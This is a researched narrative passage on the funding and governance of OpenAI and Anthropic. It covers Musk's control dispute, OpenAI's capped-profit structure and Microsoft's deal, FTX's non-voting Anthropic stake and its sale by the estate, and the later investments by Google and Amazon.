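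Over the next six weeks they negotiated who would control the new company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares. He was the largest donor and thought his stake should reflect that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also wanted to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. He told jurors he had also intended his majority stake to shrink quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

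The details of Musk's proposal make that promise less reassuring. He suggested that each new director should need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. On a board of seven, his four appointees could have blocked every new director and kept their majority for as long as he liked. The other three could also have blocked new directors, but that would only have preserved his control.

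Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. On September 20, 2017 they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could become a dictator by building AGI first, but they thought it would be a mistake to create a company in which Musk could do the same. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation, and admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had affected their judgement. Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

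The founders refused their largest donor with no replacement ready, which is fairly good evidence that they cared about who would control AGI. It is not evidence that they preferred a safety-motivated backer to an accelerationist one, because both sides described the danger in similar terms. The founders also had financial motives. Brockman wrote in his private notes that September that Musk's terms would ruin "the economics", and asked himself what would get him to $1 billion.

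In November Brockman ranked the remaining options in his notes. He and Sutskever's first choice was a for-profit company with suitable controls, and their second was a nonprofit with plenty of money. If neither was possible, they would quit and start something of their own. They told Musk they would try to raise more in donations. Musk was supportive but predicted that donors would flee when they heard the figure of $10 billion. Brockman also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Musk's lawyers later presented this as a sign that the founders had deceived him, while OpenAI says Brockman meant that it would be wrong to accept Musk's terms and then break them.

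OpenAI next considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new digital currency to the public. Musk agreed to the idea in mid-January 2018, by OpenAI's account, but rejected it on January 31 because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Brockman had also become less enthusiastic. He told Musk that the people they were approaching had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". If he was right, many people who believed in AGI would fund it only for a share of the profits.

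Musk proposed that Tesla, his car company, take over OpenAI and fund it, starting with a budget of $1 billion, but the others did not want to work there. He resigned from the board on February 20, 2018, but kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020. In December 2018 he told them that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions every year. He was right about the scale, and closer than Sutskever had been, but he also gave OpenAI zero chance of mattering next to Google unless something changed dramatically.

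### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company that could sell investors a share of its future profits, up to a limit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company in its announcement, *OpenAI LP* (2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, which gave them a financial stake but no control. The nonprofit moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the new company.

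Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, set as a multiple of their investment. In the first round the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, however valuable OpenAI became. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, when the risk would be smaller.

Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The announcement did not give the total that investors and employees could receive first, but an OpenAI representative later testified that it was "north of $250 billion". The table shows who would get what if the total were exactly $250 billion.

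| Total profits paid out | To investors and employees | To the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | nothing |
| $250 billion | $250 billion | nothing |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| $1 trillion | $250 billion | $750 billion |

OpenAI said it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone. On these figures, the nonprofit would receive more than half the profits only if OpenAI paid out over $500 billion, which would require it to become one of the most profitable companies in history. The founders thought this quite possible. If OpenAI were only an ordinary success, the cap would mean little, and investors would be treated much as they are in any startup. OpenAI removed the cap several years later.

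The rules on control were stricter. Every investor signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter, its public statement of principles, came before their financial interests, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about paying investors. These rules gave directors like Karnofsky, whose organisation had donated rather than invested, more influence over such decisions than one vote in eight would have given them.

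OpenAI told investors not to count on getting anything back and encouraged them to think of the money as something like a donation. Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement saying that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". Unlike most donors, though, they had the right to receive up to 100 times what they put in. The warning may have discouraged people who wanted a quick return, and it protected OpenAI from later complaints that it had put its mission first.

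OpenAI named two of its first investors, Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, and called its backers "mission-aligned". Hoffman was the only person on the 2015 donor list whom it named again. He sat on the board and had kept the lab running during the dispute with Musk.

Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, told Fortune (2026) that Altman came looking for money after Musk refused to provide a promised $1 billion unless he got control. Khosla invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which would be a stake of about 5%. With returns capped at 100 times the investment, his fund could receive up to $5 billion. The investment was twice the size of any first investment he had made in 40 years, and he sent his investors a letter apologising for how foolhardy it looked. Khosla told the story after OpenAI had become enormously valuable, when it made him look bold,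 but the letter suggests that he did consider the investment unusually risky at the time. It doesn't establish that he invested out of concern for the mission, because an investor who simply expected AGI to be very profitable could have accepted the same terms.

### What Microsoft's $1 billion bought

The day after OpenAI launched in 2015, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent the announcement to colleagues. In 2016 Microsoft gave the lab cheap computing in return for being named as a sponsor. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft that he planned a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. Microsoft pursued the deal even though its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, saw a conflict with the ideals of OpenAI's big donors. He wondered whether they knew about the plan, and could not imagine that, "ideologically", they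 had paid to gather talented people in an open project so that it could then become a closed, profit-making one.

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. This was the same amount OpenAI had announced in pledges four years earlier, and more than seven times all the donations OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and its returns had a lower cap of $20 billion, or 20 times its investment.

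Besides a share of the profits, Microsoft got a contract to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and to be the only supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the company. Some of its investment was therefore likely to come back to it as payment for computing, a pattern the FTC later found in other partnerships between labs and cloud companies. Altman had been working since at least December 2018 on moving OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Microsoft also got the exclusive right to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release it as open source.

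In public, OpenAI described the relationship more loosely than the contract did. It called Microsoft its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a given technology, and would refuse any licence that went against its mission. That may have been true of most of its work, but OpenAI had already promised Microsoft one exclusive licence in the contract.

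The deal left the nonprofit in control, and the terms in the court order include no board seat for Microsoft. Microsoft's influence came from supplying the computers OpenAI needed for nearly all its work. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes from a Microsoft executives' meeting the following month include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge took to refer to OpenAI. The notes are too brief to show how far Microsoft could direct the lab, but they suggest that some of its executives thought Microsoft's position was stronger than the formal terms implied.

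### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he paid for into a business that enriched them. By then he ran a competitor, xAI. OpenAI replied that he had wanted a for-profit company himself in 2017 and had left when he could not control it.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue because he had not given it the money directly. He had paid through Y Combinator's charity and through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose managers legally own the money once a donor pays it in. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument and let his main claims against OpenAI go to trial. Her ruling gave donors more power to hold a charity to its purpose than OpenAI had accepted, but that power is much harder to use than a board vote.

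The trial in Oakland, California, ended on May 18, 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He had three years to bring the case, and the jury found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, 2026, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

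The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed the purpose of Musk's donations. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Free Press Journal. OpenAI has since said that "the court has affirmed" the verdict, without saying whether it means the trial judge or the appeals court.

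## Anthropic, 2021 to 2022: Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX

Before he founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei ran OpenAI's GPT-3 project, which used at least half of the lab's computing power. He had also written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME. He therefore knew what large models cost and how OpenAI had tried to put its mission ahead of its investors. He left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and a few others.

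Explanations of the split differ. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traced it to tension between research and commercial interests after Microsoft invested $1 billion. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei talked mainly about character, saying that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy and sincere, and that anyone working for leaders who are not is "just contributing to something bad". He had directed the training of OpenAI's models, but other people decided when to release them and how the company presented itself.

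If Microsoft's money caused the split, the founders had a reason to avoid commercial investors. If they had stopped trusting OpenAI's leaders, they would have wanted firm control of the new company, whoever funded it. Both concerns probably mattered in 2021, but by 2022 the wish for control better explains their decisions.

### The Series A

On May 28, 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its first large round, the Series A. This was nearly as much as OpenAI had received in donations in five years. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic had 15 to 20 employees in its early days. It planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing, to make large models more reliable and easier to understand.

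Anthropic did not announce a valuation, but a figure of $550 million has since circulated. The fraction of the company that investors bought depends on whether that figure includes the money raised. The table compares both readings with an estimate from *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies.

| | Value before the money | Value after the money | Share sold |
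|---|---|---|---|
| $550 million excludes the new money | $550 million | $674 million | 18.4% |
| $550 million includes the new money | $426 million | $550 million | 22.5% |
| Forge's estimate | $498 million | $623 million | 20.0% |

Forge's estimate of $623 million fits neither reading. Forge based it on Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which sets how many shares the company may issue. Companies usually authorise more shares than they have issued, so counting all the authorised shares gives a maximum value. If Forge did this, Anthropic was worth at most $623 million after the round, which rules out $674 million but not $550 million. This makes it somewhat more likely that the $550 million included the new money. However, Forge does not explain its method in enough detail to settle the question, and the $550 million may have been only someone's rough guess. On any of these figures,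 the investors bought about a fifth of the company.

### What the investors wanted

Tallinn's motives are the best documented. He had met Amodei through Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and saw him regularly while Amodei was at OpenAI. He offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but never put money into it. Semafor reported that Tallinn contacted Amodei immediately when he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company.

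When he invested, Tallinn was glad that a lab focused on safety would exist, but he saw that creating another competitor was also "proliferation" and might speed everyone up. He also worried that his investment would look like approval, and discussed this at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran the institute. His published comments about the decision date from 2023 and later, when he had critics to answer, but they are credible because he had been funding safety work for more than a decade.

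Moskovitz was already funding AI safety work through Open Philanthropy, so it is reasonable to call him a safety-motivated investor. By one account, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, advised him to invest in Anthropic. Karnofsky was well placed to judge the founders, but his advice was not independent, because by then he was married to one of them, Daniela Amodei.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research also counts as a safety-motivated investor, because it was a charity concerned with dangers from new technology. It is now called Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

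Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did not cite the risk of catastrophe among his reasons for investing in Anthropic. He had met Dario Amodei through Amodei's girlfriend, now his wife. Schmidt told Big Technology that he had invested in the person more than the idea, because an investor at that stage has no information about revenue, customers or even the product. He thought Amodei was a brilliant scientist who would hire others like him, and he expected "a very interesting research lab". He also recalled, with some amusement, Amodei's promise to keep the company very small. Peter Thiel gave much the same reasons for backing Demis Hassabis.

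Little is known about why McClave invested. He also invested in the next round, which suggests that he was happy with the company but is not evidence of his views on AI risk.

Forge lists more Series A investors than Anthropic did, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture firms Boldstart and SOSV. But its list also includes several people and funds from the Baltic states, which looks more like a round for one of Tallinn's other startups. Forge may have mixed up two deals, so the extra names are weak evidence that conventional investors backed Anthropic from the start.

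### How the founders chose

Dario Amodei said in the announcement that Anthropic was "thrilled to be working with investors that support us in this mission". Most founders say something similar about new investors. He also said the company expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term, so an investor who wanted a product within two years would have been a poor match, whatever they believed about AI.

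Tallinn gave the most direct testimony, writing in 2025 that the founders could easily have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation. His impression was that they did not want the venture capitalists' profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. If he is right, Anthropic had a choice of investors that DeepMind lacked, since Hassabis had no other offer in 2010.

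Tallinn has an interest in this being true, and he was describing the founders' thinking from outside. If venture funds would have funded Anthropic anyway, his money did not create another AI lab, and he can say that he displaced investors who cared less about safety. His critics have disputed whether that justified investing.

The claim is still plausible. Amodei's team had built GPT-3, which had impressed independent researchers with its ability to write, translate and code, and Tallinn pointed out that several other groups leaving OpenAI had raised venture money from the start. But the evidence doesn't include a particular offer that the founders turned down, so it is hard to know how much they gave up. On Forge's figures, a valuation $100 million higher would have meant selling 17.2% of the company instead of 20%. Selling the extra 2.8 percentage points would have been a real but manageable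 cost to the founders and staff.

Even if the founders did refuse venture money, they may have wanted patient investors more than ones who shared their beliefs. Someone worried about extinction would probably let a lab do research for a few years without selling anything. Schmidt, who wanted to see what a group of very good scientists would do, apparently would too. His investment counts against the idea that the founders accepted only believers, but it fits the idea that they were avoiding pressure to make money quickly.

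Amodei has said he also told prospective investors that Anthropic had the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost. "Investors aren't idiots," he told Big Technology, and they understood capital efficiency. He did not say which funding round he meant, and the argument may have mattered more later, when he was asking for billions. But it would have appealed to investors whether or not they cared about safety.

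Tallinn thought it plausible that being able to point to safety-motivated backers also helped Anthropic recruit its first employees, though he was not sure. Many of the researchers it wanted were worried about AI themselves, and might have hesitated to join a lab funded by people who were not.

Personal ties make it harder to tell how much the founders chose investors for their beliefs. Amodei knew Tallinn through the safety movement, Schmidt through his girlfriend and Karnofsky as a former housemate who became his brother-in-law. Founders usually ask people they know for money first. In 2021 many of the rich people Amodei knew, or could reach through a friend, were effective altruists, so he might have ended up with a similar list of investors even if he hadn't considered their beliefs.

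Wei Dai, a computer scientist who proposed a form of digital money before Bitcoin, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He said in 2025 that he had not wanted to signal approval of its plans and views on safety, or to take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also expected that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. Dai and Tallinn both feared advanced AI and saw the danger of appearing to approve, but only Tallinn invested, so concern about safety was not enough to predict who would back Anthropic.

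### The first board, and a rival's stake

Tallinn had sat on DeepMind's board while owning about 1% of its shares. He led the Anthropic round but pressed for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy to sit on the board in his place. Muehlhauser had been executive director of Yudkowsky's institute.

Muehlhauser joined a board that included Dario and Daniela Amodei. This gave Tallinn less influence and information than his own seat would have, because a director has a legal duty to the company, not to the investor who suggested him. Tallinn could not tell Muehlhauser how to vote or expect to hear everything he learned. The Amodeis could also outvote Muehlhauser, but he could see the company's plans and object to them, much as Karnofsky could at OpenAI.

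Muehlhauser was not a complete outsider either. Moskovitz, another shareholder, funded his employer, and the husband of Anthropic's president helped to run it. These connections would have made it easier for him to raise concerns informally, but more uncomfortable to fight the founders openly.

Demis Hassabis's early investment in Anthropic did not become public until May 2026. The Financial Times' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* cited people familiar with the matter, who said he had been an angel investor, meaning he had put in his own money at an early stage. The article did not report how much he had invested or when. He could have been one of the unnamed "others" in the Series A, but that is a guess.

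Hassabis's reasons are equally uncertain. His old wish for a single careful AI project might have drawn him to a lab whose leaders took safety seriously. Or he may simply back researchers he rates highly, since he also invested in Inflection AI, which his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started, and in a company founded by his longtime collaborator David Silver. People close to Anthropic told the newspaper that Amodei regarded Hassabis as a role model. OpenAI's founders had seen him very differently in 2017.

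The investment gave Hassabis a personal stake in a lab that competed with his own. The newspaper's account does not suggest that it gave him any say in how Anthropic was run. Google later made a separate investment of billions of dollars, which came with a cloud partnership.

### The Series B

In April 2022 Anthropic announced a Series B of $580 million, nearly five times the size of the first round. Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, also took part. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Anthropic did not name Moskovitz or Schmidt this time.

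The $580 million came to more than $14 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 40 employees, much more than it needed for salaries. The company wanted to build computing infrastructure for experiments on large models, because it thought some safety problems would appear only at that scale. Amodei also spoke of gradually putting together the pieces of "usable, integrated AI systems", a small step towards products for a company that had promised a year earlier to concentrate on research.

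FTX supplied about $500 million of the round, or 86%, leaving about $80 million for everyone else. The Series A investors owned roughly a fifth of Anthropic, and to keep that fraction they would have had to buy a fifth of the new shares, for $116 million. That is more than everyone other than FTX invested, so the share held by these first safety-motivated backers must have fallen when Anthropic was just over a year old. Most of the new shares went to FTX, whose founder said that he shared their concerns.

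Forge lists the Series B price as $11.23 a share, more than four times the $2.57 price of the previous May. Big Technology reports that FTX's $500 million bought 13.56% of the company, which implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion. Forge puts the valuation at $4.02 billion, but that includes roughly $400 million that investors, including Google, added by early 2023. Without that money, the valuation is about $3.6 billion and FTX's stake is about 13.8%, close to Big Technology's figures.

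### Bankman-Fried's motives

Bankman-Fried was one of the best-known effective altruists in the world. As a student he had decided to "earn to give", or take highly paid work and donate the money, and he said he would give away nearly all his fortune. Two months before the Series B, his foundation had launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022 and made AI safety a high priority. At least in public, he fitted the definition of a safety-motivated investor as well as Tallinn did.

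Amodei described Bankman-Fried to Big Technology as an AI bull, someone who expected the technology to advance quickly and become very valuable, who was also interested in safety. That made him seem a good fit. He could therefore have bought the shares for profit, for influence over a dangerous technology, or for both. As an effective altruist who planned to donate his gains, he would have seen a profitable investment as a way to do good.

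In November 2022, after FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried agreed with a Vox reporter, in messages she published, that his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, though he added that this was not true of all of it. He was in serious trouble when he wrote this and has since explained it differently. Neither these messages nor what he said while FTX was rich is reliable evidence of his motives.

The Series B is weaker evidence than the Series A that the founders chose investors by ideology. By Tallinn's account, they may have accepted a lower price in the Series A to avoid venture capitalists. In 2022 they sold shares for more than four times as much to Bankman-Fried, who could provide most of the round by himself. Few investors of any kind would then have put half a billion dollars into a company of 40 people with no product on sale. Shared beliefs probably helped the two sides find each other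 and may explain why Bankman-Fried was willing to pay so much, but they aren't needed to explain why Anthropic accepted the money.

### Where the money came from

In November 2023 a federal jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The trial showed that Alameda had taken billions of dollars of FTX customers' deposits. Bankman-Fried had used the money to repay Alameda's lenders, make political donations, and buy property and stakes in other companies, including, according to prosecutors, the Anthropic shares. The jury ruled on the scheme as a whole and did not have to trace the $500 million invested in Anthropic separately.

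Ellison and Singh had pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. So three of the six investors Anthropic had named in the Series B were convicted of crimes connected with FTX. There is no suggestion that Anthropic knew where the money came from.

The verdict also complicates the claim that effective altruism funded Anthropic's early growth. FTX provided about 71% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. An effective altruist decided where that money went, but much or all of it belonged to customers who had wanted to trade cryptocurrency and had no say in how it was invested. Safety-motivated investors provided at most about $200 million of their own money, and less if Schmidt's and McClave's contributions are excluded.

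### Shares without votes

FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and Bankman-Fried got no board seat. Amodei said in 2025 that he had seen enough red flags to insist on both terms, and that Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out far worse than he had imagined. By then any founder would have wanted to seem wary of Bankman-Fried, but the terms date from before FTX's collapse, when he was Anthropic's largest backer and still widely admired.

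Amodei did not say what the red flags were, but anyone with friends among the effective altruists could have heard about some of them. Several early members of Alameda had left in 2018 after falling out with Bankman-Fried, and some had predicted that the firm would end badly. Alameda's great success over the next three years seemed to prove them wrong, and at least one person who had shared their doubts admitted to having been mistaken. Others stayed suspicious until at least the end of 2021. The people who shared Bankman-Fried's beliefs were also the most likely to have heard doubts about his honesty.

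OpenAI's leaders said they wanted AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone, and Amodei had helped write down those aims. He left the company because he doubted that its leaders were sincere. After that, he had little reason to treat an investor's stated concern about AI as a guarantee of how the investor would vote.

Anthropic's founders may also have withheld votes from FTX to keep control, and might have done so even if they had trusted Bankman-Fried completely. With votes, a holder of 13.56% could not have run Anthropic, but it could have joined with other shareholders on important decisions or bought more shares later. Anthropic later gave non-voting shares mainly to its strategic partners, probably for reasons unrelated to their views on safety. Tallinn's case also suggests that the founders wanted to limit investors' control, since he led a round but ended up with an ally on the board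 instead of a seat of his own.

Bankman-Fried accepted the terms, which suggests that he did not expect to steer Anthropic by voting. He could still have had influence as the obvious source of money for the next round, as Founders Fund had at DeepMind. FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 ended that possibility. Its shares in Anthropic passed to the control of administrators who had to recover money for FTX's creditors and could not vote the shares before selling them.

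## Anthropic, late 2022 to 2024: FTX's shares are sold and cloud companies move in

FTX had already paid Anthropic $500 million for shares, so its bankruptcy took no money out of Anthropic's accounts. But it hurt the company's prospects for raising more, because Anthropic's largest backer was now insolvent and all the other investors together had put only about $80 million into the latest round.

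The collapse also removed a main source of money for AI safety in general. The staff of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund resigned in November 2022, saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn were the main large funders left. Groups that had relied on the Future Fund now needed their help, and neither was well placed to also replace FTX as an investor in Anthropic.

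Some effective altruists worried about who would now control the lab. *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, did not settle the question because Anthropic's governing documents were not public. One participant correctly suggested that the shares might have no votes, but wrongly expected the FTX estate (the bankrupt company's assets and their administrators) to have great trouble getting its $500 million back.

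### The estate sells

The administrators first tried to sell in June 2023, but the buyers' checks dragged on for months and the sale fell through, according to Cryptonewz (2024). In February 2024 they asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell the shares in several batches. They said they would choose "optimal and appropriate" times after Anthropic's own fundraising, Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* reported. Waiting for a new funding round would give the estate a recent price for the shares, and Anthropic would not have to compete for investors with a seller of its existing shares. The judge gave permission later that month.

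On March 22 the estate told the court that it had found 24 buyers for about 29.5 million shares, for a total of $884 million, or roughly $30 a share. ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, bought more than half of them, 16,664,167 shares, for $500 million. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had worked after university, spent $100 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. Funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million shares. The Block gives their price as $50 million, but Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* gives just over $44 million, which fits the $30 share price better. The other buyers spent about $240 million in total. They included the Ford Foundation and the venture firm HOF Capital, according to BTW Media.

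The estate later sold its remaining 15 million shares, also at $30 each, for $452 million. The venture fund G Squared bought 4.5 million of them, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares In $450 Million Sale*. The two sales together raised about $1.34 billion, nearly 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

FTX paid $500 million for about 44.5 million shares, or $11.24 each, which is almost exactly the Series B price that Forge lists. News reports in 2024 put FTX's holding at about 8% of Anthropic, down from 13.56% when it invested. If both percentages are right, shares issued since then made up about 41% of the company. At $30 a share, an 8% holding of 44.5 million shares implies a valuation of about $16.7 billion. Published estimates of Anthropic's value at the time were $15 billion and $18 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*, so the estate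 seems to have got a reasonable price for non-voting shares.

The estate would have earned far more by keeping its shares. Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion by June 2026, according to Nolan. That was more than 50 times the value implied by the estate's sale price, though further dilution would have reduced FTX's percentage. But the administrators had to repay customers who had been waiting since 2022, and could hardly risk those customers' money on an AI company, as Bankman-Fried had.

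The shares went mostly to a sovereign fund and financial firms. None of the buyers named in these reports was a safety-motivated investor. Because the shares had no voting rights, the sale changed who would profit from Anthropic more than who ran it.

### The exclusion of Saudi money

On the day of the March filing, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. One of CNBC's anonymous sources said Anthropic's executives had cited national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*. The estate negotiated with buyers, and the court had to approve the sale. Anthropic's founders had a right to reject potential investors but were not otherwise involved in finding buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

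The Block's later article on the sale says that FTX, not Anthropic, excluded the Saudis. This is probably a mistake, because the article cites a CNBC report that other outlets read as describing Anthropic's decision. Anthropic's founders also had a reason and the right to exclude the Saudis, while the FTX estate had to raise money for creditors and had no obvious reason to turn away a rich buyer.

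It is harder to explain why they accepted Abu Dhabi. FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale* contradicts its own headline by naming Mubadala as a possible buyer, and Mubadala's company then bought the largest block. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both monarchies with enormous state investment funds, so a general objection to taking money from authoritarian governments would have excluded both.

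The reports do not give Anthropic's reasons for treating the two differently. One plausible explanation is that American officials already knew the Abu Dhabi investors. ATIC began as the Advanced Technology Investment Company, which financed the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries makes chips for the American military, and its purchases of American chip businesses had passed national security reviews. A Saudi buyer might have been less familiar to officials, or Anthropic might have expected it to cause more trouble with Washington. The founders may also have worried more about the publicity a Saudi investment would bring than about a foreign government owning non-voting shares.

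Refusing the Saudis is the clearest example from these years of Anthropic turning an investor away because of who it was. But this was a secondary sale and all the money went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic gave up no funding by refusing. If fewer bidders meant a lower price, the creditors bore the loss. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when its own funding was at stake. In July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff in a memo that Anthropic would seek Gulf money after all, according to *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025).

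### The cost of the next model

By the time FTX's estate found buyers for its shares, Anthropic had arranged to raise several times as much for itself as the shares sold for. TechCrunch reported Anthropic's plans in April 2023, based on a document the company had prepared for investors. Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, ten times as capable as the most powerful AI then available, and expected to spend $1 billion on this over 18 months.

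This project alone would cost more than Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds combined, and the $5 billion target was ten times FTX's investment. The estimate was close to Amodei's figure for the models in training a year later, even though a company raising money has a reason to exaggerate its plans.

Anthropic also told investors in the document that the companies training the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead to catch. This gave conventional investors a reason to buy shares quickly, but people worried about a race between labs would see it as a danger. Anthropic's founders could make the argument sincerely because they thought they had to be near the front to do useful safety research and influence other labs. That strategy also committed them to finding investors who could pay for it.

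The table lists the main investments that followed FTX's collapse. Some of the amounts were maximum commitments, which the investor paid in stages.

| Investor | Announced or reported | Amount | Votes and board seats | Business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | February 2023 | $300 million | No votes or board seat | Preferred cloud provider |
| Spark Capital | May 2023 | Led a round of $450 million | A partner took the new investors' board seat | None announced |
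| Amazon | September 2023 | Up to $4 billion | No board seat; notes without votes | Main cloud provider and chip supplier |
| Google | October 2023 | Up to $2 billion | No votes or board seat | Continued to supply cloud computing |
| Menlo Ventures | December 2023 | About $750 million | No seat of its own; votes not disclosed | None announced with the investment |

Google and Amazon accounted for $6.3 billion of this $7.5 billion, or 84%. Their actual share was slightly higher because Google also joined the round that Spark led. The investment arms of Salesforce and Zoom, which had commercial interests in Anthropic's models, joined that round too.

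### What each investor got

Google's $300 million investment made it Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider", according to *From FTX to Coinbase ventures* (Roberts, 2023). The Financial Times put the stake at about 10%, which would value Anthropic at $3 billion, less than the valuation at which FTX had invested the previous spring. At Forge's valuation of $4.02 billion, the stake would be closer to 7.5%. In either case, Google does not seem to have paid more per share than Bankman-Fried had, even though ChatGPT's success had by then made investors much more interested in language models.

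Google also owned DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Google's lack of voting rights limited the risk of depending on it, as did a contract that caps its stake at 15%, according to the court documents Nolan cites. Anthropic still needed Google's computers.

Spark was the first conventional venture firm to lead a large Anthropic round. Press reports put the valuation at about $4.1 billion, slightly above the valuation at which FTX had invested a year earlier. By Tallinn's account, the founders had avoided venture capital in 2021, but in 2023 they gave a Spark partner a board seat, which neither Tallinn nor Bankman-Fried had received. Spark had taken no public position on how fast AI should advance, so beliefs about risk are unlikely to explain why its partner got a seat and they did not. Anthropic needed a lead investor, and venture firms commonly ask for a seat when they lead a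 round.

Investors in that round and later ones were to elect the director together, so the seat did not permanently belong to Spark, although they chose Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either this director or 61% of the board, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. On a board of five, 61% means four people, so for these decisions a majority of three needed either Razavi's approval or a fourth vote. The list of decisions is in an unpublished agreement, so it is hard to judge how much this protected investors.

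Amazon paid $1.25 billion first and the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. It invested through convertible notes, some of which later converted into preferred stock, and neither the notes nor the stock gave it votes. In return, Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and agreed to train models on Amazon's own chips, Trainium and Inferentia. This gave Amazon a demanding customer for chips that it hoped would compete with Nvidia's, and let it offer Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Those benefits are enough to explain the investment even if Amazon did not share Anthropic's view of AI risk.

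The Amazon deal also encouraged other investors. In October 2023 Roberts mentioned rumours that Anthropic was raising another $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. Google did commit up to $2 billion that month, with $500 million paid at the start, but the rumoured valuation was too high. Menlo's investment two months later valued Anthropic at about $18 billion. Menlo reportedly raised much of the $750 million from other investors through a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold a single investment. These investors had a financial interest in Anthropic but no direct relationship with it. Menlo later started a $100 million fund with Anthropic to invest in startups that used its models.

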